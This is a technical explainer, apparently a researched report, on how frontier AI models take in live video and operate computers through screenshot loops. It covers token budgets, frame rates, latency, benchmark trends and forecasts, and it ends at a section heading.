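# Live video and live computer use as inputs for frontier AI models: what the evidence shows

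## How AI models take in live video and operate a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Live video input is a stream of camera or screen images that reaches a model while the events are still happening, unlike a recording uploaded afterwards. Both use large models that can take images and sound as well as text. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models, and the companies that build them have offered both abilities since 2024, mostly as separate products.

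Computer use is practical because a lot of software lacks a complete, modern application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program publishes for others to call. In *Here's how screenshots are becoming AI's window into your computers*, Shrivastava points to company systems, older desktop programs and government portals that have no modern API or make only some of their functions available through one. A model that can read the screen and click can still use them. Live video has different uses. Google's *Gemini Live API overview* lists shopping assistants, help inside video games, robots, vehicles and smart glasses.

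Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a public beta in October 2024, and that December Google and OpenAI each began letting users show a model live video from their cameras. In March 2025 Android Authority's hands-on report *Gemini Live's new video and screen-sharing features make it way more useful* (2025) described camera and screen sharing as Google rolled them out on phones. In August OpenAI made its live voice service generally available to developers and added image input (*Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents*, 2025). In October Google released a model tuned mainly for web browsers and not yet for whole desktops (*Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, 2025). Now, a year later, Google's computer-use tool covers browsers, phones and desktops and runs on its newest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. Google also released Gemini 3.8 Live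 on 15 September 2026 (Li, *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*, 2026) and its successor, Gemini 4 Live, at the start of December.

### The screenshot loop

When someone asks an agent to book an aisle seat on a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii, the model doesn't control the browser directly. It works through a harness, the software that feeds the model its observations and carries out its actions. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". Google's *Computer use* describes nearly the same arrangement and uses a flight search to Hawaii as its sample task, so together the two guides give a fair picture of how the booking would go.

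The harness starts a browser, preferably inside an isolated virtual machine where a mistake can do little damage. It then sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the page as it stands. (In OpenAI's version the request can go alone, and the model's first reply is often just a demand for a screenshot.)

The model returns a few lines of structured text. In Google's sample, these contain the word "click", the coordinates 450 and 120, and a note that the model intends to click the search box and type the destination. The coordinates refer to an imaginary grid of 1,000 by 1,000, so the harness has to convert them to pixels. In a browser window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the click lands 648 pixels across and 108 down. OpenAI's list has only nine possible actions: click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait, and take a screenshot. The same nine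 would work for a flight search or a spreadsheet.

The harness performs the click and waits for the page to load. Google's sample code allows up to five seconds for this, then waits one more second before taking a new screenshot and sending it to the model with the page's address. The model uses the screenshot to propose another action. Over several turns, it types the destination, picks the dates, opens the seat map and clicks on seat 14C. In OpenAI's version, the loop ends when the model's reply contains no action.

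OpenAI says the agent should ask the user immediately before certain actions, every time, including confirming a financial transaction. Google runs a separate safety check that marks each proposed action as allowed, in need of confirmation, or blocked. Its sample instructions tell the agent to fill in everything, stop before clicking the purchase button, and, once the user has agreed, fetch the latest screen before doing anything else. Both companies also tell developers to treat text on a page as untrusted, since anyone can write instructions there.

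That last instruction points to the weakness of this design, which is that the agent sees nothing between screenshots. The cycle of taking a screenshot, reasoning, acting, waiting and taking another screenshot is called the screenshot loop, and the interval between two screenshots is the observation gap. The gap includes the time the model spends reasoning, so a setting that makes the model reason more also lengthens the gap. If another passenger takes seat 14C during the gap, or an advertisement slides over the seat map, the agent still clicks where it last saw the seat. Such a click is a stale action, meaning one that was right for the screen the agent saw but is wrong for the current screen. Google warns developers that unexpected pop-ups, notifications and layout changes can confuse the model, and advises them to start each task from a known, clean state.

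OpenAI's current tool widens the gap in one respect, because the model may return several actions at once and the harness runs them all in order before taking the next screenshot. This saves turns, but the model chooses the later actions from a screenshot taken before the first one. That hardly matters when filling in a passenger's name and date of birth, but it might when choosing from a seat map that other people are using.

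Screenshots also use up tokens, the small units in which models process their input and output. In text, a token corresponds to a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI recommends sending screenshots at full resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this makes clicks more accurate. If they use too many tokens, it suggests shrinking them, but the harness must then convert the model's coordinates back to the original size.

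A harness can pass the model text as well as pixels. Browsers and operating systems keep an accessibility tree, a text description of buttons, fields and labels that lets screen readers speak them aloud to blind users, and an agent can read this text instead of the picture. Seat 14C might appear there as a button with the label "14C, aisle, available". Web pages have a related structure, the document object model or DOM, and OpenAI's guide describes a harness in which the model writes short scripts to inspect it. This kind of text is compact and gives an exact target, but it helps only where the software supplies it. A seat map that the airline draws as a single image may supply nothing useful. A reading of the tree can also go out of date, just as a screenshot can.

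### A live video session

A live session uses one connection that stays open and carries sound, images and text to the model and speech back. Developers using Google's Live API send microphone sound as a continuous stream. They send video as individual images, at most one per second, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. The sample code in Google's *Send audio and video streams* takes a picture from a webcam, shrinks it to 768 by 768 pixels, compresses it, sends it, and waits one second before repeating.

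A model can receive far fewer images a second than the camera produces. Google limits Gemini 3.8 Live to one frame a second, so the model receives at most one in thirty frames from a webcam that films at 30 frames a second. Pydantic, which publishes a software library for building agents, also sends one frame a second in its example of using a camera alongside a microphone, and describes such continuous images as an approximation of live video. Google did not state a frame rate in its announcement of Gemini 4 Live.

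The pictures in a live session are much like those in the screenshot loop, but they are timed differently. In the loop, the harness waits for the model's reply and carries out the action before taking the next screenshot, so a slow model gets fewer pictures. In a live session, frames go out on a timer whether or not the model has finished with the last one.

Tokens from live video and audio accumulate during a session. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* gives rates of 258 tokens per second for video and 25 for audio. The whole session has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time, which is 128,000 for the Live API. Google's documentation for Firebase, its platform for app developers, puts the resulting limit at about two minutes for video with sound and fifteen minutes for sound alone. These limits are much shorter than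 the token rates imply. At 283 tokens per second for video with sound, the window would last about seven and a half minutes. Either length is short for an assistant meant to watch someone perform a task such as cooking dinner. Developers can extend a session by turning on compression of its history. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* gives a maximum session length of 60 minutes for its own live service, which takes speech and images.

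A computer-use agent takes its turn each time the harness sends it a screenshot. Live sessions have no signal that clear, and most systems have relied on sound to determine when the model should respond. Voice activity detection software identifies when a person is speaking. The model answers when the person stops, and if the person interrupts, the Live API discards the rest of the answer and any pending function calls. Google also offers a setting that lets the model leave irrelevant speech unanswered.

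In this arrangement, pictures have mostly not prompted the model to respond. Pydantic notes that an image does not trigger a reply by itself; the model uses it at the next spoken, written or manually created turn. One developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Realtime WebRTC video works, but the model never speaks proactively*, fits this description, though it covers only one set-up. The model received the video and could answer questions about it, but never spoke when a person walked into the frame.

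Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* describes the most recent change, a preview feature called proactive video in which the model follows a camera or screen feed and speaks up when the scene changes. An early tester is Aira, a service that connects blind people and people with low vision to human interpreters over video. Infobae's *Gemini 4 Live está ayudando a usuarios con discapacidad visual* (2026) explains that the older camera sharing relied on users asking questions, and someone who cannot see a room may not know what to ask about it. Vinu Somayaji, Aira's chief technology officer, calls knowing when to speak one of the hardest problems in live AI. He says the new model gets it right, but Aira is not a neutral judge because it worked with Google to evaluate the feature.

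Latency is the delay between an input and the response to it. Google reports a latency of 0.39 seconds for Gemini 4 Live, down from more than a second in the previous generation. The figure measures the time until the first sound, which for harder requests may only be an acknowledgement while the model keeps working. Frame rate is a separate limit. A model that receives one frame a second can be more than a second late in remarking on something that happened just after the last frame was sent, even if it starts to answer in under half a second.

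### Where the word "modality" fits

An input modality is a kind of data that a model can take in. Live video is one, and Google's overview lists it alongside audio and text. Computer use fits the term only loosely, because the screen arrives as a still image, which these models could already read, and the mouse and keyboard are outputs. Google and OpenAI both offer computer use as a tool that a developer switches on. The tool adds a repeated cycle in which the model looks at the screen and then acts.

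Live video and computer use are easy to confuse because a live session can also include a shared screen. When a user shares a screen with Gemini 4 Live, the model watches the screen and talks about it, but the user still does the clicking. Live control of a computer would require the model to receive frames continuously as the screen changes and to act without pausing for a screenshot. The parts for this exist to some degree. Gemini 3.8 Live can call functions in the background while a conversation continues, and a developer could in principle connect those calls to a mouse and keyboard, though it is uncertain whether the result would work.

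### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who describe video and computer screens as the next inputs for frontier models tend to run four claims together:

1. A model can accept the input.
2. It can use the input reliably.
3. It can act on the input in time.
4. The input will matter more than other inputs do.

Developer documentation is enough to settle whether a model accepts an input. Google's service takes camera frames, OpenAI's takes screenshots, and nobody disputes either.

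Measuring an agent's reliability requires repeated trials and someone to check the outcomes. An agent that books the right seat in a demonstration may still book the wrong one a fifth of the time, and the audience couldn't tell that from a single success.

Timing is separate from reliability because a correct answer can come too late. Google says in its Firebase documentation that the Live API is unsuitable for fast-changing video, such as play-by-play in high-speed sports. The service accepts the video, but one frame a second is too few to follow the game. A test that pauses the screen until the model has finished thinking can measure reliability very well while giving no information about timing.

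The claim about importance is a comparison, and partly a forecast. An agent could become fast and reliable at using screens and still rarely need them if most software offered a good API or a readable text description. OpenAI's guide already describes the harness in which the model writes scripts as often a better fit for work that involves loops, conditions or inspecting a page's structure, and says it can save time and tokens. But some programs can only be used through a screen, and the documentation doesn't show how much of the world's work is done in them.

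Forecasts, calculations, demonstrations, experiments and records of real use are each much more relevant to some of these four claims than to others, so it matters which claim each piece of evidence supports.

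## Arguments and forecasts about video and screens as the next inputs

People who expect more from video and screens tend to argue for one part of the prediction at a time. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, an announcement from the San Francisco start-up Standard Intelligence, argues for video: "Building a general computer agent requires an internet-scale video corpus." *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026), from the start-up Steelman Labs, argues for screens because an agent "must be able to use any interface a person can". Both start-ups are building the kind of system they recommend. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and several universities, says that language models remain "fundamentally limited by a text-only interface". Together the three supply most of the case for the prediction, though none states all of it.

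### The screen as a general interface

Almost every program has a screen interface, but many lack a usable API. An agent that could use screens as well as a person could, in principle, do any job done at a computer without help from the companies that make the software. Steelman Labs lists filing taxes in a government portal, fixing a text document and testing a website as examples. It adds that bypassing an interface can have side effects because the designers didn't plan for it. In the flight booking, for instance, the seat page might show that row 14 is beside an exit and require passengers to confirm that they can help in an emergency. A request sent straight to the airline's server might skip that step.

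If this argument is sound, it supports the claim that screens will matter more than other inputs, but not that models use them reliably or quickly. Steelman Labs leaves open the empirical question of how much valuable work depends on a screen. That amount could shrink because vendors can add APIs, and an agent that writes code can sometimes build a missing connection once and reuse it.

The case against screen input is that agents have alternatives, including the command line (where a user types commands instead of clicking), APIs and the accessibility tree. To add up a price list of 400 rows, a script reads the file in one step. An agent working from the screen has to scroll through a series of screenshots, each of which uses tokens, and avoid misreading a digit. The objection gets stronger as models get better at programming, since they can then do more of the work without looking at the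 screen.

In tests, agents given a website to operate often write code that contacts its server directly, and both sides can cite this behaviour. Steelman Labs attributes it to a lack of skill, because clicking a button is easier than reverse-engineering a site and a model that could click properly would do that instead. A sceptic would say that the models have found the better tool. The two sides disagree about what a model would do if it could click as well as a person. An experiment could give one model the same tasks twice, once with only the screen and once with every tool, and compare the cost and the results. The test would be fair only if the model were already good with a mouse.

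A further objection is that much office work is static. OSWorld, a widely used standard test for computer-use agents, includes tasks such as adding page numbers to a document and duplicating slides. In such tasks the screen changes only when the agent acts, so video at thirty frames a second would mostly repeat the same picture. This counts against continuous video for office agents, but not against screenshots. The objection depends on office screens staying still for long enough, which is less certain when the work involves calls, notifications and shared documents.

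These objections hardly apply to live video from a camera. A kitchen or a street has no API or accessibility tree, so someone who can't see it has no text version to use instead. The open questions are whether the model can interpret the video correctly and respond in time.

### Recordings and motion

Standard Intelligence mainly argues that computer agents need training video on a scale similar to the internet text that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from. By its account, the largest open dataset of computer actions holds less than 20 hours of video at 30 frames a second. Over two decades, people have put millions of hours of recordings of film editing, programming and video games online. The company says it has assembled 11 million hours of video. The recordings don't include the users' keystrokes and mouse movements, so the company uses a second model to infer them.

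If this argument is sound, it gives reason to expect that agents can become reliable, and perhaps fast, with enough recordings to learn from. Recordings are plentiful, but it is much less certain that they contain what an agent needs. Written text often includes its author's reasons, while a recording of someone moving a figure from one spreadsheet to another seldom shows why they moved it. Standard Intelligence notes that most actions in its data have no transcript before them. People also record some kinds of work far more than others. Many film themselves playing a game or modelling a gear in 3D, but a clerk settling insurance claims has no audience for such a recording and probably has a duty to keep the claims confidential.

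Both start-ups also argue that current designs handle motion poorly. Steelman Labs writes that the screenshot loop misses all information about timing, and that running it ten times faster would only fill the model's context sooner. Standard Intelligence lists scrolling, 3D modelling and games among the tasks that current designs cannot capture. A person dragging the corner of a shape in a modelling program watches it change and stops when it looks right, whereas an agent in a screenshot loop has to choose the end point in advance, release the mouse, look at the result and correct it.

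The argument from motion bears on the claim about acting in time only for tasks that depend on motion, where occasional screenshots are not enough. Neither company estimates how much paid work depends on motion. Developers are working to reduce the delay before a model responds. An and colleagues describe a shift from models that wait for a complete clip to models that take in and produce data at the same time, with a shorter wait for the first output as a main design target.

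### Yann LeCun's objection

An and colleagues make a broader argument for video. They argue that a model that learns only from text understands the world indirectly, without grounding in sensory signals. They most favour a single network that handles text, images, sound and video as one kind of token.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees about the problem but proposes a different solution. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that infants learn how the world behaves largely by observing it, and that machines should too. But nobody can predict most of what a camera records in detail, so a model that tries to predict every pixel in the next second of a street scene wastes computation on the leaves of the trees. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each part of the video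 into a compact description and learns to predict the descriptions of missing parts. These descriptions can leave out details that are both unpredictable and useless.

If LeCun is right, video matters a great deal, but feeding frames to a language model won't deliver what supporters of that approach hope for. His doubt that current models can use video reliably rests on the empirical premise that models trained to predict the next token will fail to learn how the world behaves, however much video they receive. An and colleagues point to Emu3.5, a single network that learned from text, images and video by next-token prediction alone. Emu3.5 is evidence that such training can work, but it doesn't establish how much the network learned about how objects behave.

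Standard Intelligence already combines the two approaches. It describes the training of its video encoder, which compresses frames, as similar to that of V-JEPA, a video model from LeCun's line of research at Meta. On top of the encoder, it trained a model to predict the next keystroke or mouse movement, much as a language model predicts the next word.

LeCun's argument is about how a model learns, not what input it receives while it works. A model could learn from millions of hours of video and then operate a spreadsheet well from still images.

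### AI 2027's computer-use forecasts

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It forecast that the best agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator, and 80% in early 2026. Its footnotes put a skilled non-expert's level at 70% in one place and 80% in another. People tested by OSWorld's creators completed about 72% of the tasks.

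Agents reached the first figure slightly late. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, reports that a system built by the company Simular around GPT-5 passed 65% on 3 October 2025. This result doesn't exactly match the forecast, because the system was tested on OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition of the test, and it made ten attempts at each task and selected one. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best score by the end of the year was 72.6%, about seven points below the figure forecast for early 2026.

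Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, graded a different set of forecasts. In a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, the median respondent predicted that the best OSWorld score would rise from 24.5% to 60% by the end of 2025. The actual score was nearly 13 points higher than that prediction. *AI 2027* had forecast progress a few months too early. Neither error is large, given that the best score nearly tripled.

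Alongside the forecast of 65%, Kokotajlo and Alexander predicted in *AI 2027* that the computer-using agents of mid-2025 would "struggle to get widespread usage". AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), judges this prediction correct but gives no usage figures. It also finds that, overall, progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the calculation, so the higher estimate adds no evidence about computer use.

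The AI Futures Project's newest timelines update, from November 2026, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the group's list of posts. The August forecast relied on how much AI speeds up programmers, how much money AI companies earn, and how long a programming task a model can complete. It did not measure video or screen use. Forecasters can evidently expect very fast progress without making either input central to it.

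Both do appear in the scenario as training material. In 2027, the fictional leading company pays people billions of dollars to record themselves working through long tasks, and it trains its model on lots of video games. A year earlier, its best model is still bad at games it hasn't played before.

### METR's comparison across domains

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human professional. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measure from programming to other fields. In software, science questions and competition mathematics, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. On two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were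 40 to 100 times shorter, or 1 to 2.5 minutes compared with a software horizon of 100 minutes. The computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind.

METR ran no new computer-use tests for this. It took published scores and estimates of how long people need for the tasks, and fitted a curve in which the odds of failure rise with the length of the task:

odds of failure = e^(β × log₂(t/h))

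Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how steeply difficulty rises with task length. When t equals h, the model is as likely to succeed as to fail. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, which are not enough to estimate both h and β, so it used a β of about 0.6 from its software tasks. At that value, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR warns that this leaves high uncertainty about OSWorld in particular.

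The curve also gives a rough idea of how the horizon has changed since. OSWorld tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, written when the best systems scored a little over 40%. That score corresponds to a horizon of just over a minute, and the 72.6% score from late 2025 corresponds to nearly six minutes. These estimates are rough because they treat every task as if it were of median length, and METR's own method would give somewhat different numbers.

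Software horizons have kept growing too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the test tasks and found the same doubling time since 2019, about seven months. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast for software horizons looked clearly too conservative by early March.

OSWorld has little room left to measure further progress. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a harder successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In July, Steelman Labs reported a best full-completion rate of 20.6%, which would correspond to a time horizon of about twenty minutes on METR's curve. But agents completed many of the tasks by bypassing the interface, so this horizon partly measures programming ability.

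The reason for the original gap is uncertain. METR suggests that poor tools may be the cause, since OSWorld traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But it notes that this might not explain WebArena, where agents read the text structure of the page and did about as badly. In early 2025, at least, giving agents a text description of the screen was not enough to make them good at using it.

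METR found that a time horizon made little sense for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, accuracy would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR then checked whether long videos were easy because most of the footage was irrelevant. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the segments needed for each answer, and the length of those segments made almost no difference. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. All of these videos were finished recordings, so the comparison is not a forecast for live video.

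### From a score to usefulness

The trend in OSWorld scores can be used to forecast the next score if the trend holds, but forecasting usefulness requires further assumptions. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks take little effort to run and score, so developers can train on them. It doesn't know whether performance on real work lags by a constant factor, in which case usefulness would follow the same curve some time later, or improves at a slower rate, in which case the gap would keep widening.

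A benchmark's choice of tasks also limits what its scores show. Epoch AI judges that a near-perfect score on OSWorld would mean a model can do simple, realistic tasks in popular applications on Linux. It would not show that the model can use an insurer's claims system, which is not simple and usually doesn't run on Linux.

Reliability is also a problem, since an agent that scores 72.6% fails more than one task in four. If a trip requires three tasks of this difficulty, such as booking the flight, booking the hotel and putting both in a calendar, all three succeed only 38% of the time, assuming failures are independent. The traveller has to check each one to know whether it worked. Time horizons have the same limitation, since they mark the task length at which a model fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a horizon is closer to what a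 new hire or outside contractor could do in that many hours than to what an experienced employee could.

Forecasters can also underestimate real-world effects. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. That revenue came from all of the companies' products, so it isn't evidence that customers had adopted computer-use agents.

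Epoch AI also found that OSWorld scores tend to rise with scores in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. If so, much of the improvement on OSWorld may have come from models getting better at nearly everything, which would make it weak evidence that screens in particular are becoming more important.

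## What calculation shows about tokens, frame rates and delay

A test score describes one model on one set of tasks. Some limits on video and computer use apply to any model, however capable, because they depend only on how many tokens each image uses, how often images arrive and how long the system takes to act. Anyone can calculate these limits on paper, and they mostly affect whether a model can act in time.

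### How much video fits in a context window

The number of frames a model can take into account at once is a simple division:

frames held = context length / tokens per frame

Google's video guide lists 258 tokens per frame at the higher of two resolutions, so a context window of a million tokens holds about 3,900 frames. That is 65 minutes of video at one frame a second, or about two minutes at 30. The calculation assumes that every frame uses the same number of tokens and that nothing else takes up space. Sound, questions and the model's reasoning would shorten these times.

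Resolution matters as much as frame rate. For the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens for a video frame by default and 280 at the setting for reading dense text. For still images it goes up to 2,240 tokens, a setting it recommends for computer use. A million-token window would fill up as follows:

| Tokens per frame | Frames held | At 1 frame a second | At 30 frames a second |
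|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (default for video) | 14,300 | 4 hours | 8 minutes |
| 258 (higher resolution, video guide) | 3,900 | 65 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 2,240 (still image for computer use) | 446 | 7 minutes | 15 seconds |

An agent that watched a screen at 30 frames a second, at the level of detail Google recommends for screenshots, would fill its context window in 15 seconds.

Measured token use is fairly close to the calculated figures. GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* reports that a 30-minute news broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high. At Google's rates, including 25 tokens a second for sound, the totals would be 171,000 and 549,000. Processing a whole day of one channel at low resolution cost $4.55. At 30 frames a second, it would cost about $92 if the price and the tokens per frame stayed the same.

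Live sessions can cost much more than this suggests. In the forum post *Gemini Live 2.5 token counting*, a developer reported that an hour of live video at one frame a second should have used 0.93 million tokens, but Google's billing page showed about 9 million. The cause is unclear, but the service may have charged for earlier frames again each time the model responded.

### How often an agent misses something

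Suppose an agent looks at the screen every T seconds, and a notification appears at a random moment and stays for d seconds. If d is at least as long as T, the agent is certain to get a picture of it. If d is shorter, the notification has to appear within the last d seconds before a look:

chance of being seen = d / T

With a two-second notification and a look every five seconds, the chance is 40%.

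Real screenshot loops can be slower. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a mean of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the action on ten OSWorld tasks. The harness then waits before taking the next screenshot. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* that this wait ranges from 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official agent scripts. The interval between screenshots is therefore roughly 6.5 to 16.5 seconds, and the chance of seeing the notification falls from 31% at the shortest interval to 12% at the longest.

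A live session at one frame a second would always capture a two-second notification. Movement is harder to detect because a single frame doesn't show whether a raised hand is going up or down. A gesture lasting 1.5 seconds would appear in two frames half the time and in only one frame the other half.

The formula fails when the agent causes the event. If a "Saved" message appears as soon as the agent clicks and disappears two seconds later, a harness that always waits three seconds before taking a screenshot will miss it. Waiting one second would always catch the message, but might capture other pages before they finish loading.

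### How often a click lands on a changed screen

The risk of a stale action, such as a click on seat 14C just after another passenger has taken it, depends on the rate r at which relevant changes occur and the delay L between looking and acting. If changes come independently at a constant average rate, the chance that none occurs during the delay is e^(−rL), so:

chance that a step is stale = 1 − e^(−rL)

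With one relevant change a minute and a delay of 6.5 seconds, about 10% of steps are stale. Over twenty steps, the chance of at least one stale action is about 89%. Getting that chance below 10% would require either cutting the delay to about a third of a second or, at the same delay, having relevant changes only about once every twenty minutes. Changes may well be that rare in a spreadsheet that nobody else is editing, but probably not in the seat map for a popular flight.

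The rate of one change a minute is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on which changes count as relevant. A ticking clock in the corner doesn't count, because the click is still valid. Su and colleagues also leave out clicks that were wrong from the start.

The formula also applies only to sudden, occasional changes. A target that moves steadily will always have moved by the time the click arrives. At 16 pixels a second, it moves 104 pixels in 6.5 seconds, which is enough for the click to miss most buttons.

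But delay alone doesn't determine whether an action fails. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared two runs in which an agent tried to click a disappearing notification. Both runs had a delay of 400 milliseconds, and both failed. In one, the notification vanished after the agent had decided to click but before the click arrived, so delivering the click faster would have helped. In the other, the notification vanished before the agent had decided, but the agent's latest picture still showed it, so a fresher picture would have helped.

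In another of Chen and Wang's tests, an agent had to click a moving balloon. When it aimed at the balloon's position in its first picture, it missed in all 100 trials at each of the higher speeds. When the software replaced those coordinates with the balloon's latest observed position, the agent hit it every time, although the model took just as long to respond. The relevant delay in the formula is therefore the age of the newest picture that can still change the action, and a system can reduce it without a faster model. The test was simple because the right action was always to click the same balloon, and only its position changed.

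### Fewer frames and smaller ones

The simplest way to save tokens is to sample fewer frames. Halving the frame rate doubles the length of video that fits in a given number of tokens, but it also doubles T, the time between frames, which halves the chance of seeing a very short event.

Choosing frames by their content wastes fewer tokens. Google offers a mode in which the model moves through a recording and loads only the parts it needs to answer the question. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves quality by about 7%. The mode suits finished recordings because the model can go back for a frame it skipped. In a live session, it can do so only if the harness has kept the frames. A harness can also compare each new frame with the last and send it only if something has changed. This removes nearly all the frames from a still office screen and loses little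 information, but it saves much less on video filmed by someone walking down a street.

Another option is to compress each frame into fewer tokens. Google's default of 70 tokens per frame fits four times as much video as its 280-token setting, but loses small text and fine detail. It is also one thirty-second of the number of tokens Google recommends for a computer-use screenshot. A model could follow a shared screen at that resolution but misread the price of a seat.

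Some systems compress video by dropping the parts of a frame that repeat the previous one. *Speak While Watching* (Lin, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites TimeChat-Online, which removes up to 80% of visual tokens this way. At 258 tokens a frame, an 80% reduction would let a context window that holds about two minutes of video at 30 frames a second hold nearly eleven. But the software could mistake a small, important change, such as one digit in an account number, for repetition and drop it.

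### Forgetting and taking notes

A long enough session will fill the context window, however small the frames are. The usual remedy is to discard the oldest material as new material arrives. Google's *Session management with Live API* describes a sliding window of this kind, which lets live sessions continue indefinitely. But the model loses access to whatever is discarded. If someone asks where they left their keys after the frame that showed them has been discarded, the model can't answer from the video.

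A system can also summarise what it has seen. In *Think While Watching*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model, to do this as the video arrives. The software divides the video into segments of up to a minute. After each segment, the model writes a short note about the people, objects and actions in it and adds the note to a list. It consults the whole list when asked a question.

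On StreamingBench, a test of questions about video that arrives in stages, the notes raised the accuracy of the version with four billion parameters from 52.4% to 57.4%. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly indicates its size.) Doubling the length of the segments reduced the amount of text the model wrote by about a quarter and lowered accuracy to 55.3%. Halving the length increased the amount of text by a quarter without improving accuracy.

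The model writes each note before the user asks a question, so a note may leave out the detail the user asks about. It might record that a man put a mug on the table but not the colour of the mug. In this experiment the model could still refer back to the earlier frames, so the result doesn't show how well notes would work alone. An assistant would have to rely on them once the frames no longer fit.

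### Reusing computation

For every token it reads, a language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to refer back to that token later. Software can store them in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Over an hour of video at one frame a second, a model that reread all the video so far every second would process about 6.5 million frames in total, while a model with a cache would process each of the 3,600 frames once.

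Wang and colleagues measured how many tokens their model had to process before it could begin an answer. The number fell from about 31,200 when the model received the whole video at once to about 2,300 when it had already processed most of the video before the question arrived. Because they didn't measure this in seconds, the result doesn't show how long a user would wait.

A cache takes up processor memory and grows with every frame. The model must also compare each new token with everything stored, so responses tend to slow as a session goes on. A cache doesn't enlarge the context window either, so the limits in the table still apply.

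### Watching while writing

Many live video systems still alternate between taking in frames and writing text, and while such a system writes, it is blind. Wang and colleagues calculate what this costs. Let ρ be the rate at which video arrives divided by the rate at which the model can process it. After the model has spent some time writing, it needs a further period to catch up:

catch-up time = ρ / (1 − ρ) × writing time

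Suppose one frame arrives each second and the model can process 1.25 frames a second, so ρ, the arrival rate divided by the processing rate, is 0.8. If the model stops processing frames for ten seconds to write an answer, ten frames pile up. It then takes 40 seconds to catch up, because new frames keep arriving. At a ρ of 0.9, catching up takes 90 seconds, and at 1 or more the model never catches up. The lag grows in proportion to the time spent writing.

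The models alternate between taking in frames and writing because of how they keep track of order. Each token gets a position number, and normally the frames and the model's words share one sequence of numbers. The next frame's number depends on the length of the current answer, so the model has to finish writing before it can take in the frame. Lin and colleagues removed this dependence in three ways. One starts the answer and the next frame from the same number, another gives video and text separate sequences that both begin at zero, and the third starts the text's sequence after a large gap.

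With any of these schemes, the model can take in the next frames while it writes about the last ones. If it receives m visual tokens and processes Rv of them a second, and writes k text tokens at Rt a second, the delay for each step changes from a sum to a maximum:

alternating: m/Rv + k/Rt

in parallel: the larger of m/Rv and k/Rt

If watching takes 0.6 seconds and writing takes 0.4, doing both at the same time shortens the step from 1 second to 0.6. The greatest possible speedup is twofold, when watching and writing take equally long. When watching takes 0.9 seconds and writing 0.1, the speedup is only about 11%. These theoretical figures leave out the time needed to coordinate the two processes. Even a twofold speedup would be small compared with the thirtyfold increase from one frame a second to 30.

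The effect on quality was mixed. Lin and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier open model, on 20,000 examples and had it describe clips of 5 to 30 seconds as they played. GPT-5 rated the fluency of the descriptions from 1 to 5. The alternating version averaged 2.84, because new frames kept interrupting its sentences. The version with separate sequences, which the researchers recommend, averaged 4.56, close to the 4.84 of a model given the whole clip first. It also did better on a measure of how close the descriptions were in meaning to human ones. But it scored lower on CIDEr, which compares the wording with human descriptions, at 12.5 against 20.1 for the alternating version and 35.4 for the model given the whole clip.

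Wang and colleagues also use separate position numbers, along with two caches, one for the incoming video and one for the text. Ideally, no backlog forms, but they expect some in practice because scheduling and maintaining the caches take time.

### A fast watcher for a slow agent

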